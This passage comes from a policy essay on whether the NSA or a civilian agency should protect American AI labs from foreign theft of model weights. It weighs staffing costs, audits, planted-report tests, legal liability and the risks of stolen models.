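Salaries would be a small part of the cost. If a civilian body needed 300 specialists at $400,000 each, it would spend $120 million a year on them, while Nevo expects secure data centers to cost tens of billions. Recruiting them would be harder than paying them, because CISA is already short of staff and many of the best candidates work for the NSA.

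The lost protection is harder to estimate, but another invented example shows what it depends on. Suppose foreign services mount ten serious operations against American labs each year and the NSA learns of four in time. If the labs' own defenses would have stopped three of those four anyway, direct warnings prevent one theft a year. If the relay delays one warning in five until it is too late, it allows one extra theft every five years on average, compared with one every year for the fully separate body. The relay therefore keeps most of the benefit unless attacks become so fast that a few hours usually decide whether they succeed, and AI may well speed them up.

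### Which safeguards would be costly to fake

An exploitative government could sign a published charter as easily as an honest one could, then override it in secret. A charter is still worth having because employees and judges need a written rule before they can say that someone has broken it.

A ban on staff transfers to offensive units does a bit more. It should apply in one direction only, so that a civilian body could still recruit from the NSA. The draft SL5 standard similarly limits where the most trusted lab employees can work after they leave. But a transfer ban would only stop staff from moving, and an exploitative government could still get their notes.

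Outside audits would hurt such a government more, if the auditors could also inspect the offensive side. Logs at CISA record only what people sent through official channels. Planting false information would be a better test. An auditor could give the lab's protectors a report of a flaw that doesn't exist, with details that appear nowhere else, and later search the NSA's files for those details. Finding them there would show that someone had passed them on. A few such tests each year would make regular leaks risky, though they might miss a single leak about one very valuable flaw.

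A rival would still have to trust the auditors. American auditors might satisfy the labs and Congress but not Beijing. Engineers from a neutral country would be more convincing, but the NSA is unlikely to let them search its files, and Chinese officials remember that the CIA once secretly owned a Swiss encryption company. The auditors could at least publish each flaw the protectors had reported, with the date, once a fix was available, so Chinese engineers could check the list.

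How well legal penalties work depends on who can bring a case. An exploitative government is unlikely to prosecute officials for following its own secret orders. It would have more to fear from a law that let AI labs and software makers sue for large damages, protected employees who exposed a breach, and stopped the government from blocking the case by claiming that the evidence was secret. An honest government would risk only some false accusations and some exposure of its methods by passing such a law, while an exploitative one would risk being sued if any of its employees ever talked. Such a law, together with audits that reach into the NSA, is probably the hardest safeguard to fake, and a foreign government could read the law for itself.

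### The danger of a weak protector

Someone who cares about stability could accept all of this and still prefer the NSA, because a stolen model may be more dangerous than a rival's suspicion. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that theft could erase years of technological advantage and worsen the race between countries. A thief could also remove a model's safeguards and share the model with others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that no publicly confirmed theft of model weights was known as of December 2025, so nobody can judge from experience how much harm one would do.

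A foreign service that stole an American model could lose control of it through carelessness, as the NSA did with EternalBlue. China might want a copy of Mythos but not want one to reach criminals who attack Chinese banks. So even a rival that hopes to steal the model has some reason to want the lab to keep everyone else out. A civilian body that got every lab to SL3 would stop most of those other thieves, but not the best state hackers.

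Arnold (2025) argues in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that this is far too weak. He compares the leading labs to private nuclear facilities and wants staff with security clearances, government-audited data centers, and a security playbook from the NSA, with help from FBI counterintelligence. The comparison supports strict security but doesn't settle who should provide it, since a civilian commission regulates security at American nuclear power plants.

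The choice depends on how many thefts a government would accept to avoid one crisis. In the example above, the relay allowed four extra thefts in 20 years, and the fully separate body allowed 20. Suppose either arrangement would also prevent one crisis in that time, in which a frightened rival would have sabotaged an American lab. The relay would be worth having if the crisis did more than four times as much harm as a theft, and the separate body only if it did more than 20 times as much.

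The government also can't build a civilian relay quickly, so it could begin with NSA staff behind a barrier and hand the work over as the civilian body hired people. Since a promise to do this later is easy to make, Congress could write a date into law after which NSA employees may no longer work inside the labs. If the civilian body wasn't ready by then, Congress would have to extend the deadline in public, where a rival could see it.
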